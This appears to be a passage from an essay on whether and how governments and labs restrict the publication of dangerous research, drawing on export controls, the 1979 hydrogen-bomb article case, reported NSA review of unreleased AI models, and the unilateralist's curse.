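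Export controls limit the transfer of listed goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners, sometimes including a foreign colleague in the same building. US rules exempt research meant for open publication, so they can discourage researchers from sharing their work more selectively. This was one difficulty with the plan to redact the H5N1 papers.

Courts have left it unclear how far these controls can reach. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A panel of appeal judges ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme violated freedom of speech, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In January 2025 the US government announced licence requirements for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, exempting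 weights that anyone could already download. In May it said it would rescind the requirements.

A government may also ask a court to forbid publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. American courts are very reluctant to do so. The best-known exception in science began in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified material and had worked out the design from public documents, interviews and visits to factories. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked the article. Warren accepted that mistakenly blocking it would damage press freedom, but thought that mistakenly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

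The order stayed in force for about six months. In September, a newspaper in the magazine's home city printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published in November. No higher court ruled on the order, so it is a weak precedent. The case suggests that a judge may block a publication if the feared harm is great enough, but also that suing one publisher does little to stop others and may prompt them to publish.

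### Scrutiny out of public view

Officials can avoid the courts if companies cooperate in private. In December 2026, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them. The Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not establish why the government keeps it quiet.

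The article does not name the models, give the reasons or identify the legal power the government used. Lotz quotes the NSA's later denial that it is slowing technology, but that denial does not address the claim about rejected models.

There is a fair case for involving the NSA. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models and handle a sudden crisis in encryption. Publishing the reason for each decision could also reveal what a model can do. But without published reasons, a company that the agency turns down can't compare its case with earlier ones, and the public can't tell whether a delayed model was dangerous, politically awkward or useful to the NSA itself.

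The agency may soon have formal rules for one subject, cryptography. After reportedly requesting a pause in cryptography research, it began considering security clearances for sensitive work and limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with commercial AI, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin (2026) adds in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the government might see findings first. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts said such controls would harm national security.

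Clearances would reduce the risk of theft, but they would also exclude most foreign citizens and leave fewer people able to spot a mistake. Giving the NSA a first look could help if the agency warned defenders, but it could also use the time to exploit the flaw. A written rule would still be better than a private request, because people can read it, criticise it and challenge it in court.

### Secrecy as an excuse

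The main objection to these restrictions is that people can call information dangerous when it is only valuable or embarrassing. Partnership on AI warns of a company whose restrictive policy "claims to be motivated by responsible publication" but is meant to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, because the evidence is in the material they can't see. A company can also have both motives, as with GPT-3, and one that sincerely fears misuse may not always notice that it also profits from its caution.

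But advocates of restraint point out that one careless publisher can undo everyone else's caution. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when any one of several groups can, acting alone, take an action that affects everyone.

Suppose that several laboratories have independently made the same discovery and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory tries honestly to judge this, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that the discovery stays secret is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each laboratory, so the chance that somebody publishes rises quickly:

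| Laboratories with the discovery | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The outcome in this example depends on the most optimistic laboratory, even though none of them is reckless. If the ten laboratories voted and published only if at least six were in favour, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about one in 7,000. Wasil and colleagues apply the same reasoning to building AI, arguing that even if nine in ten developers are careful, the least careful may be the most likely to release a dangerous system.

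The calculation assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to be right or wrong together. Ten of them may then be little more dangerous than one, and a vote would help less. Laboratories also have to know about each other before they can vote, and asking around about a dangerous discovery can spread it.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. Suppose publishing a finding would do good, but an author, an employer, a conference, a committee and a government agency must all approve it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Giving everyone a veto therefore replaces the risk of careless publication with a similar risk of needless secrecy. The curse is a reason to decide together, but it doesn't justify a general preference for withholding findings.

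GPT-2 and the hydrogen bomb article both fit the example. Leahy held back his copy of GPT-2, but Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs. Judge Warren barred one magazine from publishing the hydrogen bomb article, but a letter to a newspaper made the order pointless. In each case, restraint by a single holder delayed release by months, which is a poor reason to keep something secret indefinitely.

Dealing with both problems requires a body that can bind everyone who has the finding, and a public record detailed enough for others to challenge its decisions. Navaie's committee would create the record but could bind only the people who agreed to use it. The US government can bind every American company, though not foreign ones, and reportedly does so without any record. It could keep a log like the committee's and publish, for each model it delays, the date, the general type of risk and when it will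 reconsider. This would tell an adversary very little about how the model works.
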